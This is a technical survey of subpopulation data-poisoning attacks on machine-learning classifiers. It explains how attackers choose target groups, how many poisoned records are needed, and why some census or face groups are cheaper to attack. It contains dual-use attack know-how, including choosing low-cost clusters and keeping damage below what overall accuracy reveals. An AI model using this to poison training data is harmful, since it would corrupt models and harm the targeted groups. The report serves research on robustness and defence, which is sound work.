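# Data poisoning aimed at subgroups: which groups are most vulnerable, and what an attacker gains by choosing its target

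## Data poisoning and attacks on a chosen group

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples to make a machine learning model behave as the attacker wants. In a subpopulation attack, which is a form of data poisoning, the attacker tries to raise the model's errors on one group of inputs, such as photographs of elderly men or census records of divorced mechanics, without changing its performance on other inputs. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) named and defined the attack in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, and later work builds on their definition.

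The attacker needs a way to get examples into the training set, and large datasets offer many. Jagielski and colleagues point out that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages whose links at least three Reddit users had interacted with, and that Google trains word-prediction models on data from Android phones. A few Reddit accounts or phones would have been enough to contribute data. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an interactive explainer, gives two examples of why an attacker might target a subgroup. A malware author might want a detector to pass one type of malware as harmless, and someone else might want a hiring filter to favour or reject people of a certain demographic.

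### How a classifier learns, and how false examples mislead it

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. Much of the research on subpopulation attacks uses a classifier that predicts income as its test case. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) holds records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each record consists of features (such as age, education, occupation and weekly working hours) and a label, which is the right answer. The developer splits the records into training data, which an algorithm uses to set the model's parameters, and test data, which the developer uses to measure accuracy. The algorithm never uses the test data, because a model can memorise its training examples and still do badly on new people.

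Suppose the predictor uses only years of education, e, and weekly hours, h, to compute the score s = 0.5(e − 12) + 0.1(h − 40) − 1. A positive score means "above $50,000" and a negative score means "below". The decision boundary is the straight line where s equals zero in the plane of education and hours. Someone who works 45 hours a week scores 1.5 with 16 years of education, which is "above", and −0.5 with 12 years, which is "below".

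Training searches for the weights that minimize the loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the labels. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys), where s is the score and y is +1 for "above" and −1 for "below", together with a penalty on large weights. A record for the person with 16 years of education adds nothing to the hinge loss if it is labeled "above" and 2.5 if it is labeled "below". Forty such records falsely labeled "below" add 100 to the total, because false labels count the same as correct ones. The algorithm will shift the line if the shift lowers the loss on those forty records by more than it raises the loss on the genuine records it then gets wrong.

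A neural network's decision boundary can bend around a small region, but a linear model's boundary is straight, so it cannot shift in one place without also moving elsewhere. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) shows this on artificial two-dimensional data made of clusters. Poisoning one cluster hardly moved a linear model's boundary, but the boundary of a network with two layers and 300 nodes bent to fit the false labels.

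### The older aims of poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Early poisoning attacks aimed at availability, meaning they degraded the whole model until nobody could use it. In one case from 2008, attackers put long runs of words from legitimate mail into spam messages used for training, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Such attacks are powerful but conspicuous, since any developer who tracks the model's ordinary performance figures will see them fall. They also require control of a large share of the training data, which Jagielski and colleagues put at something like 10% or 20%.

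At the other extreme, the attacker in a targeted attack wants the model to misclassify one known input, or a handful, and classify everything else correctly. The amount of poisoned data can be small, but the attacker has to know the exact inputs in advance and gains nothing on any other input.

Backdoor attacks instead rely on a trigger, a pattern the attacker adds to inputs. In BadNets, a 2017 attack that NIST treats as the first of the kind, the trigger was a small patch. Researchers added it to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choosing. The trained network then assigned that class to any image with the patch and performed normally on images without it. To use such a trigger, an attacker must be able to alter both the training data and the inputs the trained model receives. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) lists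 later work on federated training, where many devices train one model together, and on contaminated data for large language models.

Jagielski and colleagues place subpopulation attacks between targeted attacks and availability attacks. A subpopulation attack becomes a targeted attack when the chosen group is a single input, and an availability attack when the group includes every input.

| Attack | Where the attacker wants errors | What should stay accurate | Altered inputs after training? |
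|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Everywhere | Nothing in particular | No |
| Subpopulation | On a whole group, including members nobody has seen yet | Everything outside the group | No |
| Targeted | On a few known inputs | All other inputs | No |
| Backdoor | On any input with the trigger | Inputs without the trigger | Yes |

NIST and the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) discuss subpopulation attacks under targeted poisoning rather than as a separate category. That is defensible, since both kinds of attack leave most inputs unaffected, but it hides a difference in what the attacker has to achieve. Jagielski and colleagues cite an earlier attack on pictures of green cars, whose designers made a model misclassify a chosen set of images. The designers did not check whether the model would also misclassify other green cars, as it must for a subpopulation attack to succeed.

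### The definition and the attacker's powers

Write M_clean for the clean model, which the learning algorithm produces from the clean training data alone. The attacker contributes a set of poisoned examples, D_p, and training on both gives the poisoned model, M_pois. The attacker also picks a filter function F, which returns 1 for an input that belongs to the group and 0 for any other. Jagielski and colleagues then define target damage, in effect, as

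$$\Pr\big[M_{\text{pois}}(x)\neq y\mid F(x)=1\big]-\Pr\big[M_{\text{clean}}(x)\neq y\mid F(x)=1\big].$$

Here x is an input and y its label, both drawn from the data distribution. Each term is the probability of a wrong answer on an input from the group, so target damage is the poisoned model's error rate on the group minus the clean model's. Collateral damage is the same expression with F(x) = 0, so it measures the damage outside the group. The attacker wants high target damage, collateral damage near zero, and a small D_p.

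Suppose the clean model makes correct predictions for 90 of 100 people in the group and the poisoned model for only 55. The target damage is 35 percentage points. If the group makes up 1% of the population and there is no collateral damage, accuracy over the whole population drops by 0.35 of a percentage point. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy could easily miss that drop or attribute it to chance. Target damage and collateral damage are both net figures, so if poisoning spoils twelve predictions and corrects two, the net loss is ten correct predictions.

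Jagielski and colleagues estimate both kinds of damage on test data that neither the model nor the attacker has seen. A network that had only memorised some false labels would show little damage on this data. They count any error as a success for the attacker, but note that the definition is easy to tighten to require a particular wrong answer. The malware author would need the tighter definition, because the attack is useful only if the model classifies the malware as harmless.

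A threat model sets out what the attacker knows and can do. In the paper's threat model, the attacker can add a small number of training examples but cannot remove or change existing ones. The attacker does not know the victim's training data or the trained model's parameters, and cannot alter the inputs the model later receives. These assumptions fit someone who posts material on the web and waits for a developer to collect it with other training data.

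The attacker does have a separate dataset from the same distribution as the victim's, enough computing power to train a comparable model, and knowledge of the loss function and the model's architecture. The separate dataset is probably the most demanding assumption. Public datasets make it plausible for faces or film reviews, but less so for a bank's customer records. Knowing the architecture matters less, because when Jagielski and colleagues drop that assumption in one experiment, the attack gets weaker but still works.

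### Label flipping

The simplest poisoning method is label flipping, which adds ordinary-looking examples with the wrong label. For example, a group might have 40 records in the training data, most of them labelled "above $50,000". The attacker takes members of the same group from the separate dataset, labels them all "below $50,000", and adds them to the training data. The poisoning ratio, α, is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean examples in the group. At α = 2, the attacker adds 80 records, so poisoned records in the group outnumber clean ones by two to one.

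If the model can treat these people separately from everyone else, training will tend towards answering "below" for them, because that answer now fits most of their records. The separation also limits the damage to predictions for other people. When a group's records are similar to its neighbours', moving the decision boundary for the group also moves it for the neighbours. The added records are hard to pick out because only their labels are unusual.

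According to NIST, ruining a model altogether by label flipping may require poisoning a large share of the training data. When the target is a group, the amount of poison needed scales with the group's size, which can be a tiny fraction of the dataset. In one experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, adding 29 images to a training set of 7,000 raised the error on one group of faces by 50 percentage points. For images, where pixel values vary continuously, they also tried adjusting the flipped examples mathematically to make each do more harm. They used only label flipping for text and tables, where small continuous changes are hard to make.

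Gupta and colleagues use a variant that flips labels already in the training set instead of adding records. For a group of n examples, they flip αn/(1 + α) labels, which gives the same ratio of false to honest labels. But the two attacks leave different amounts of clean data. With 300 examples and α = 2, an attacker who adds data brings in 600 false records and leaves the 300 clean ones in place, while one who flips existing labels changes 200 and leaves only 100 clean. Flipping labels also requires write access to the victim's data, a stronger power than Jagielski and colleagues grant the attacker. These differences matter when comparing the two papers' figures.

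### Two ways of drawing the group

Jagielski and colleagues loosely describe a subpopulation as a set of inputs that are close together by some measure of distance. They offer two methods for turning this description into a filter function.

FeatureMatch selects inputs that share chosen annotations, such as everyone with a given education level, race and gender. It suits an attacker who already has a target group in mind, but the attacker needs those annotations for the separate dataset. The model does not need them as input. In the face experiments, the model received only pixels, and poisoning by race and age band still harmed the intended groups.

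ClusterMatch needs no annotations. The attacker trains a stand-in model on the separate dataset and runs each example through it. Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and inputs that the network treats alike tend to have similar representations. The attacker compresses these lists to a few dimensions and runs k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into a set number of clusters around central points. Jagielski and colleagues mostly used 100 clusters. The attacker picks one cluster as the target, and the filter function returns 1 for any new input whose nearest centre is that cluster's.

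The resulting groups do not always match a named category. Some of the face clusters consisted mainly of older white men or of bearded men, with exceptions. But the model separates these groups somewhat from the rest of the data, which suits an attacker who wants little collateral damage. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless define their groups by annotation. They accept that such groups are harder to poison, but argue that real attackers are more likely to care about meaningful categories than about clusters.

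### The datasets

UCI Adult, the census data described above, appears in all three of the main studies. The others are collections of images and text:

- *UTKFace* contains over 20,000 photographs of faces with age, gender and ethnicity annotations. Jagielski and colleagues trained models to predict gender from them and left out children under 15.
- CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describe, has 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. It has no demographic annotations, so Jagielski and colleagues found groups in it by clustering.
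- MMLab's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* provides 202,599 pictures of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no attributes each. Gupta and colleagues used the attributes for hair colour, age, skin tone, beard and chubbiness to form groups, and gender as the label to predict.
- CivilComments is an archive of reader comments from about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. According to TensorFlow's *civil_comments*, Jigsaw later added labels for toxicity and for mentions of identity. The task is to spot toxic comments, and Gupta and colleagues' groups combine the two kinds of label, as in "nontoxic, Buddhist".

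### Which group, and who chooses it

Jagielski and colleagues argue that the choice of filter function matters as much to the attacker as the choice of poison. They suspected that groups near the decision boundary, where the model has low confidence, would be easier to attack. But they did not work out what makes some groups more vulnerable than others, and they left the question of which groups are at highest risk to future work.

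This report addresses two questions: which groups are easiest to harm and why, and how much more harm an attacker can do when free to choose the target. A fixed-target attacker has a given victim, such as the malware author's own product, and must use as much poison as that group requires. A free-choice attacker wants to do damage somewhere and may search through a hundred clusters for the one that requires the least. This freedom would be useless if every group required the same amount, but groups differ.

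## How a group's vulnerability is measured

Researchers testing the same groups on the same model can disagree about which group is most vulnerable because they hold different things fixed. One method is to add poison in proportion to each group's size and compare the accuracy lost. Another is to set a target error rate and count the poisoned examples needed to reach it. Researchers may also want to know how many people each poisoned example harms. All of these measurements depend on the attack used, which may be much less effective than the best one available.

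### Damage at a fixed poisoning ratio

Jagielski et al. and Gupta et al. fix α, the ratio of false to real records in a group's data, and compare target damage across groups. At α = 1, half of every group's data is false, so a difference in damage reflects how the model handles the groups. The comparison does not account for the number of false records the attacker needs, which is ten times as high for a group ten times as large.

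The ranking of groups by damage can change with α. Jagielski and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network on UTKFace. At α = 1, the hardest-hit group defined by race and age lost 40 percentage points of accuracy, and the hardest-hit cluster lost 22. At α = 2, the losses were 40 and 56. Damage can also fall as the amount of poison increases. On Adult, the worst loss for any group defined by education, race and gender was 31 points at α = 0.5, 47 at α = 1 and 25 at α = 2. Jagielski and colleagues attribute such drops to the irregular loss functions of neural networks, and saw none with convex losses, where training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Small test groups probably add noise as well. Gupta and colleagues included CelebA groups with as few as ten test images, and one extra mistake in a group of ten adds ten points of damage.

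The clean model's accuracy on a group also limits target damage. If the clean model already gets 40% of the group wrong, poisoning can lower accuracy on that group by at most 60 percentage points.

### The poison needed for 50% error

Rose and colleagues fix the error and measure the poison. Their attack difficulty is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\,\min\big\{|D_p| : M_{\text{pois}}\text{ misclassifies at least half of the group}\big\},$$

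where D is the clean training set. In their version of Adult, which has 15,682 training records, a difficulty of 1% means about 157 poisoned ones. Every group in a dataset shares the same D, so ranking groups by attack difficulty amounts to ranking them by the number of poisoned examples.

Earlier experiments counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the whole group, so a few outliers often determined how many poisoned examples were needed. Imagine a group of 40 in which 90 poisoned examples make the model misclassify 37 members, but 600 are needed for all 40. The figure of 600 reflects how hard the last three are to target rather than how vulnerable the group is. Individual inputs differ a great deal. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 900 attacks on single aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10, and 59%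 of them worked in every trial while 17% worked in fewer than two trials out of five.

A threshold of 50% error counts a group stuck at 45% as unharmed. The UTKFace group that lost 40 points started from perfect accuracy, so its error never reached 50% at any ratio that Jagielski and colleagues tried, whereas the worst-hit cluster passed 50% at α = 2. Rose and colleagues mention the alternative of recording the highest error an attacker can cause with a given share of poison, but leave it to future work.

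### An example in which the measures disagree

A hypothetical training set of 10,000 records includes two groups on which the clean model makes no mistakes. Group A has 40 members. Forty poisoned records raise its error to 30%, and sixty raise it to 50%. Group B has 400 members, and 400 poisoned records raise its error to 50%.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | More vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target damage at α = 1 | 30 points | 50 points | B |
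| Attack difficulty | 60 / 10,000 = 0.6% | 400 / 10,000 = 4% | A |
| Members misclassified per poisoned record, at 50% error | 20 / 60 = 0.33 | 200 / 400 = 0.5 | B |

Group A is more vulnerable than group B by attack difficulty only because A is small. Relative to its size, A takes more poison, with 1.5 false records for each honest one, compared with one for B. The two measures rank the groups differently because attack difficulty divides the amount of poison by the size of the whole training set, while α divides it by the size of the group.

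The number of members misclassified per poisoned record can be calculated from target damage. Poisoning a group of m members at ratio α takes αm records and causes dm members to be misclassified, where d is the target damage, so each record causes d/α misclassifications. At a fixed α, this measure therefore ranks groups in the same order as target damage. But the harm that matters is usually to the people the model classifies after training. If a group's share of those people is twice its share of the training data, each poisoned record harms twice as many members as it would if the shares were equal.

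Attack difficulty is the most useful measure for an attacker who can insert only 100 records, because that is too few to bring B to 50% error. An attacker who can insert 400 records and wants to mislead as many people as possible should choose B, where the attack causes 200 errors, since A has only 40 members. An attack on A is harder to notice, because its 20 errors lower overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the 200 errors in B. Someone auditing how robust a learner is to contaminated data would do better to compare damage at equal α.

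### Groups the comparison leaves out

Rose and colleagues measure attack difficulty only on group members with the negative label, which in Adult means people who earn $50,000 or less, so that an attack succeeds whenever the model predicts "above". "Women with college degrees" therefore means the low earners among them, and the results do not cover attacks that make the model underestimate high earners' incomes. The results are also harder to compare with those of Jagielski and colleagues, whose groups can contain both labels. If 70% of a group are low earners, a model that predicts "above" for everyone is wrong about only 70% of the group, so 50% error is harder to reach than in a group with one label.

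They also drop every group on which the clean model already reaches 50% error. An attack on such a group needs no poison, so its difficulty is zero and it would reveal nothing about poisoning. This removes 9,591 of 21,908 groups (44%) in their synthetic datasets and 1,602 of 4,338 (37%) in Adult.

Excluding the worst-served groups is sensible for studying what makes an attack difficult, but it is a serious limitation for studying whether badly served groups are easier to harm. Among the remaining groups, one with 45% clean error needs only five more percentage points of error for the attack to count as a success. All else equal, measuring attack difficulty therefore makes poorly served groups look vulnerable, while measuring target damage makes them look robust because that measure has a ceiling.

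### What an observed attack can prove

Attack difficulty is the size of the smallest poisoned set that works. Nobody can search every set an attacker could build, so a successful attack gives only an upper bound on this size. If an attack succeeds with 500 examples, the smallest set that works has at most 500, but it could have 50.

The measured damage can vary widely with the attack method. Jagielski and colleagues attacked the same ten groups of faces at α = 1 in three ways, again retraining only the network's last layer. Plain label flipping caused an average target damage of 8.4 points. Adjusting the flipped images with a gradient method took about 40 seconds and raised the damage to 15.5 points. A method based on influence functions, which estimate how changing one training example alters the trained model, took 5.4 hours and raised it to 38.6 points.

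More elaborate attacks are not always stronger. When Jagielski and colleagues trained all the layers of a network, the gradient method did worse than label flipping (18.2 points against 23.5), and influence functions were too slow to run. Label flipping alone is a doubtful basis for comparing this network with the one in which only some layers were trained. It makes the fully trained network look nearly three times as vulnerable (23.5 points against 8.4), but influence functions reached 38.6 points on the partly trained one.

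Rose and colleagues used stronger attacks, in which the attacker tries to make training reproduce a target model that already errs on the group. The main one comes from *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020). The attacker trains a model on the data so far, finds the example on which that model's loss most exceeds the target model's, adds the example to the training data, and repeats. This attacker can invent features as well as labels and knows the victim's training data, so the resulting counts of poisoned examples apply to a much more powerful attacker than the one in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments.

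The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends heavily on the target model. For one synthetic group, Rose and colleagues needed 87 with one target model and 647 with another that fitted the clean data worse. They therefore tried target models with error rates from 50% to 100% on each group, ran the attack again using the resulting models as new targets, and kept the smallest successful set. The second run produced the smallest set for 3,736 of the 12,317 remaining synthetic groups, but for only three of 2,736 groups in Adult. They acknowledge that they don't know how close these attacks come to the best possible one.

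### How a weak attack can misrank groups

Suya and colleagues' results show that a weak attack can't be relied on to overstate the number of poisoned examples needed by the same factor for every group, so it may rank the groups' vulnerability incorrectly. They attacked a logistic regression, a simple linear model, on three clusters of low earners in the Adult dataset, all of which the clean model classified perfectly. They compared their method with the older KKT attack, which tries to reproduce the target model exactly using copies of very few distinct examples.

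Which group looks most vulnerable can depend on the attack used to test it. With about 1,600 poisoned examples, the KKT attack cut accuracy on Cluster 0 to 37% but left Cluster 1 at 96%. With about 1,460, it left Cluster 2 at 90%. Suya and colleagues ran their own attack until the trained model closely matched a target model that misclassifies the whole cluster. Cluster 1 needed the fewest examples, 1,630, compared with 2,005 for Cluster 0 and 2,428 for Cluster 2. The researchers explain that logistic regression makes the KKT attack's search very hard to solve, so Cluster 1's 96% accuracy is better evidence that the search failed than that the group is robust.

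Which group counts as more vulnerable also depends on the error threshold. Suya and colleagues' attack passed 50% error on Cluster 0 between 400 and 800 poisoned examples, and on Cluster 1 between 650 and 980. Straight-line interpolation puts those points at roughly 710 and 860, which would make Cluster 0 the easier target at 50%, even though the attack needs fewer examples to take over Cluster 1 completely.

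### Proving limits on the true cost

A proof that no attack can succeed with fewer than a certain number of examples would close the gap from below. Suya and colleagues prove such a limit for reaching a given target model. Leaving aside the penalty on large weights, the number of poisoned examples must be at least

$$\frac{L(\theta_p)-L(\theta)}{\max_{x,y}\,\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)-\ell(\theta_p;x,y)\big]}$$

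for any rival model θ that fits the clean data better. Here θ_p is the target model, L the total loss on the clean data and ℓ the loss on a single example. The numerator is the rival's lead on the clean data, and the denominator is the most that one poisoned example can do to reduce it. If the lead is 300 and one example can recover at most 2, the attacker needs at least 150.

When Suya and colleagues attacked Adult clusters on a linear model with hinge loss, the lower limits on the number of poisoning examples needed to produce their target models were 1,667, 1,831 and 1,863. Their attack used 1,866, 2,097 and 2,163, at most 16% above the limit. But each limit applies only to one target model. An attacker who wants half the group misclassified can accept any model that does this, and another model may require far fewer examples. Rose and colleagues therefore expect large improvements to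 come from choosing better target models rather than from finding better ways to reach them.

A certificate is a proof that a prediction withstands every attack of a given kind and size. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first exact certificates for neural networks. They apply to very wide networks and attackers who flip existing labels, but the method could handle only a few hundred labelled examples. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) made the calculation fast enough for CIFAR-10 in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. Their method computes the exact number of flips needed to change the prediction for a single input.

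Older certificates give only a cautious minimum for the number of flipped labels a prediction can withstand. One common kind divides the training data among many models that vote, and assumes that one flipped label can change any model's vote. If 31 of 51 models vote for the right class and 20 for another, six changed votes reverse the result, so the certificate guarantees safety against five flips. If changing each vote actually takes four flips, the attacker needs 24. Sabanayagam and colleagues note that such guarantees underestimate robustness by different amounts for different models, which makes comparisons hard.

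The number of label flips needed to mislead a group cannot be worked out from the numbers needed for each member alone, even when those numbers are exact. The developer usually trains the model once, so one set of flips has to mislead all the chosen members together, and flips that mislead one member may do nothing to another. For this reason, Sabanayagam and colleagues also built a collective certificate that covers a whole test set at once. The individual numbers do set a minimum, though. If the ten members of a group need 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 flips, an attacker needs at least five flips to mislead any five of them, because at least one of those five needs five or more on its own.

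Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, where n is the number of clean examples the most data-efficient learner needs to get a given input right. For an input that takes 100 examples to learn, the limit is on the order of 100 poisoned examples in 10,000. The limit varies between inputs in the same group, so the ranking of groups can depend on whether a researcher compares their averages, medians or weakest members.

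## Where a group lies relative to the rest of the data

The best-supported explanation for why some groups are more vulnerable than others is geometric. The fewer errors a model must make on other inputs in order to get a group wrong, the easier that group is to attack. Rose and colleagues reached this explanation by attacking about 15,000 groups, most of them in artificial data and the rest in census records.

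In two dimensions, a linear model's decision boundary is a straight line, which can separate a corner of a cloud of points from the rest but cannot isolate the middle. An attacker can cause errors on a group in the corner by tilting the line a little. To reach a group in the middle, the attacker has to move the line across much of the cloud, and every correctly labeled point it passes adds to the training loss.

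### Artificial data with adjustable separation

Rose and colleagues began with two-dimensional datasets, where they could plot each attack. Each dataset contains two clouds of points, one for each label, sampled from Gaussian distributions. They varied the distance between the centres of the clouds (class separation) and the fraction of points that get a random label (label noise). They generated ten random datasets for each combination of thirteen separation values and eleven noise values, for a total of 1,430.

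The researchers used k-means to split each dataset into 16 clusters and treated the negative points in each cluster as a target group. Of these groups, 12,317 needed poison. The victim was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier trained on the hinge loss. The researchers used model-targeted attacks to measure how hard each group was to attack.

On average, groups became harder to attack as the classes moved apart and easier as the noise grew. When the clean model was at most 70% accurate, most groups could be attacked with few poisoned points. When it was more accurate, the number needed varied far more from group to group. In one poorly separated dataset of 2,000 training points, even the hardest group took only 70 poisoned points, or 3.5% of the training set's size. In a well-separated dataset, the figure ranged from just over 5% to just under 36% across groups.

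Groups take less poison to attack when the two classes are poorly separated, because changing the model's answers hardly raises its loss on the clean data. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* shows an extreme case in which all the labels are random, with 963 positive points and 1,037 negative ones. The clean model classifies every point as negative. Classifying every point as positive would add only 74 mistakes, so a little poison is enough to change the answer. The effect is similar when the labels are mostly right but the classes overlap, since no straight line then does much better than the others. Groups in such data also tend to have many errors already or to lie close to the boundary, so less change is needed to bring them to 50% error.

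This only works if the two labels are about equally common. With 1,600 negative points and 400 positive ones, labelling every point positive would make 1,200 more mistakes than labelling every point negative, and pushing a group towards the rarer label could be much harder.

Even in the random data, groups near the middle tended to be somewhat harder to attack than groups near the edge. In well-separated data, the difference is large. One group on the edge of a cluster was easy to attack even though the clean model was accurate. Attacking a group in the middle of a cluster took more than 800 poisoned points, and it was hard even to build a target model that misclassified this group without misclassifying many other negative points.

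### Why the loss on clean data sets the price

The training algorithm picks the model with the lowest total loss on all the data, so the lower limit on poison introduced earlier applies here, with the clean model θ_c as the rival. The model loss difference, Δ = L(θ_p) − L(θ_c), is how much higher the loss on the clean data is for a target model θ_p that errs on the group. The poisoned examples must make up this difference. If each can make up at most M, the attacker needs at least Δ/M of them, again ignoring the penalty on large weights. With Δ = 120 and M = 3, the attacker needs at least 40 poisoned examples.

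Suppose a group of 50 people lies on the edge of a cluster, and the clean model classifies all of them correctly with zero loss. The target model adds 2 to the hinge loss of each member and of ten neighbours, so Δ is 60 × 2 = 120 and the attacker needs at least 40 poisoned examples. If the group were in the middle of the cluster, any line that misclassified its 50 members would also misclassify 190 other people. Δ would rise to 240 × 2 = 480, and the attacker would need at least 160 poisoned examples, even though the group's size, clean accuracy and clean loss would be the same.

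The exact bound of Suya and colleagues also counts the penalty and, as before, holds for any rival model θ:

$$|D_p|\;\ge\;\sup_{\theta}\;\frac{L(\theta_p)-L(\theta)+N C_R\,\big(R(\theta_p)-R(\theta)\big)}{\sup_{x,y}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)-\ell(\theta_p;x,y)\big]+C_R\,\big(R(\theta)-R(\theta_p)\big)}.$$

N is the number of clean training examples, R(θ) is the penalty on the model's weights, C_R sets how strongly that penalty counts in training, and "sup" means the largest value. The proof is by contradiction. With fewer poisoned examples than this, some other model would still have a lower penalised loss on the combined data, so training would not produce θ_p.

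The penalty can raise or lower the bound. Suppose Δ = 120, M = 3 and N = 10,000, and the rival is the clean model. If the target model's larger weights make its weighted penalty 0.001 higher than the clean model's, the bound is 130/2.999, which rounds up to 44 examples. If its weighted penalty is 0.001 lower, the bound is 110/3.001, which rounds up to 37.

M depends on how extreme an example the attacker can submit. The hinge loss grows without limit as a point moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary, so an attacker who could submit any feature values could make M arbitrarily large and shrink the bound towards zero. In real data, feature values are usually limited. Pixel values have a fixed range, and 53 of the 57 features in the processed Adult data are yes-or-no.

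A small Δ does not by itself prove that an attack will succeed, because Δ/M is only a minimum. But Suya and colleagues also prove a guarantee in the other direction for convex losses with a suitable penalty. Within T poisoned examples, their attack produces a model whose loss on any single example exceeds the target model's by at most

$$\frac{r(T)+\Delta}{\gamma T},$$

where γ is a constant for the given target model and task, and r(T) grows only like the logarithm of T. If γ stays the same, the number of examples that guarantees a given closeness to the target model grows roughly in proportion to Δ. Since Δ appears in both the minimum and the guarantee, it should track what attacks cost in practice.

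### The choice of target model

The attacker can pick any model that gets half the group wrong, so the smallest loss difference a researcher finds may be larger than the true minimum.

A poor choice of target model can require many more poisoned points. Two attacks by Rose and colleagues on the same group took 87 and 647 points, although both target models misclassified the whole group. The attack algorithm takes only the target model as input, not the attacker's goal. If that model also differs from the clean model in places unrelated to the group, the attack uses poisoned points to reproduce those differences. For example, an attacker could shift the whole boundary sideways to cover a group near one end of it, but tilting the boundary would disturb fewer of the other points.

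Suya and colleagues had found the same pattern in attacks on overall accuracy. They trained SVMs to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and built target models with two methods, an original and an improved one that gave a lower loss on the clean data at about the same error rate. At roughly 15% error, the original method's target model had a clean loss of 5,428, and the attack needed 6,762 poisoned examples to come close to it. The improved method's target model had a clean loss of 4,642, and the attack needed 3,206. The improved method also reduced the number of poisoned examples needed at 5% and 10% error.

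The amount of poison fell by 53%, while the loss fell by only 14%. This is consistent with the bound because Δ includes only the loss above the clean model's loss, and M can also differ between target models.

### Four possible predictors

Rose and colleagues compared attack difficulty with four properties of each group: the smallest model loss difference among the target models they generated, the clean model's accuracy on the group, its loss on the group, and the group's size. Only the model loss difference correlated strongly with attack difficulty, both on the artificial data and on the Adult dataset.

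Two groups in one of the well-separated datasets show why the other properties fail to predict how much poison an attack needs. The groups were about the same size and the same distance from the boundary, and the clean model classified both perfectly, yet one took half as much poison to attack as the other. Clean accuracy and clean loss depend on how far a group's members are from the boundary, but not on which other points are nearby. A group close to the boundary can still take a lot of poison to attack if it is surrounded by points that the clean model classifies confidently. Jagielski and colleagues had suspected that groups near the boundary would be the easiest to attack, but these results suggest that closeness alone does not predict vulnerability well.

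Part of the correlation with model loss difference follows from the set-up. The researchers measured the loss difference on the same collection of target models that they gave to their attacks, and the theorems above already relate that difference to the number of poisoned points such attacks need. The experiments do show that the relationship holds across thousands of groups, even though M varies and the attacks stop at 50% error rather than at the target model. They are weaker evidence that loss difference would predict how many poisoned points a quite different kind of attack would need.

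The results also don't prove that the other three properties are irrelevant. Rose and colleagues tested them one at a time, and note that a combination might predict difficulty well, or that one of them might matter within a narrower selection of groups. Size does matter in some experiments with other models and measures.

### Groups in the census data

For the Adult dataset, Rose and colleagues formed groups of low earners from every combination of up to three categorical features, such as occupation, sex and education. The number of poisoned records required again varied widely among the 2,736 groups that needed any. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* reports that the attack took 1,490 poisoned records for people who had never married and 281 for divorced craft-repair workers, although the clean model classified both groups perfectly. The difference is less striking given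 that the never-married group is much larger, and a model that misclassifies more people usually has a higher clean loss.

Loss difference is abstract, so the researchers also looked for recognisable traits of groups that take little poison to attack. One candidate is the share of positive labels among similar people, which they call ambient positivity. For a group such as low-earning women in clerical jobs, it is the share of high earners among all women in clerical jobs. Among groups that made up 1% to 2% of the training set and that the clean model classified perfectly, the attack tended to need less poison when ambient positivity was higher.

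The loss difference explains why. Suppose a group has 200 low earners, and the clean model predicts "below $50,000" for everyone who shares their traits. A target model that predicts "above" for all of them adds 2 to the loss of each low earner, or 400 in total. But it also corrects the clean model's mistakes on the high earners, and each correction lowers the loss by 2. If there are 20 high earners, Δ is 360. If there are 80, Δ is 240. With M = 3, the minimum number of poisoned records falls from 120 to 80, because the additional high earners' honest records already favor the target model.

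This trait leaves much of the variation in attack difficulty unexplained. Difficulty varied widely among groups with a share between 0.2 and 0.3, even though they were all similar in size and perfectly classified. It also varied between two groups of female clerical workers that differed only in relationship status. Attack difficulty was 0.07 for those recorded as "Not in family" and 0.02 for those recorded as "Unmarried", which is about 1,100 and 310 poisoned records, respectively, in a training set of 15,682.

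The two groups of clerical workers made up 1.3% and 1.1% of the training set, so size cannot explain why the attacks took about 5.4 poisoned records per member for the first and 1.8 for the second. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* leaves open whether differences like this reflect real properties of the groups or are outliers produced by the experimental set-up. A stronger attack might need fewer poisoned records for the "Not in family" group. For now, a description of who belongs to a group is not enough to tell how vulnerable it is.

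### Separation in whole datasets

Attacks on overall accuracy provide related evidence. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, added 3% poison to several standard datasets and found that the best attacks seriously damaged some and hardly affected others. They explain the difference with two ratios based on the scores a linear model gives to the clean data. One divides the distance between the two classes' average scores by the spread of scores within the classes. The other divides the same distance by the range of scores a poisoned example could have. A dataset with high ratios should be robust. The table gives their results for linear SVMs.

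| Dataset and task | Clean error (%) | Added error (points) | Separation / spread | Separation / poison range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten 6s and 9s | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult, income | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
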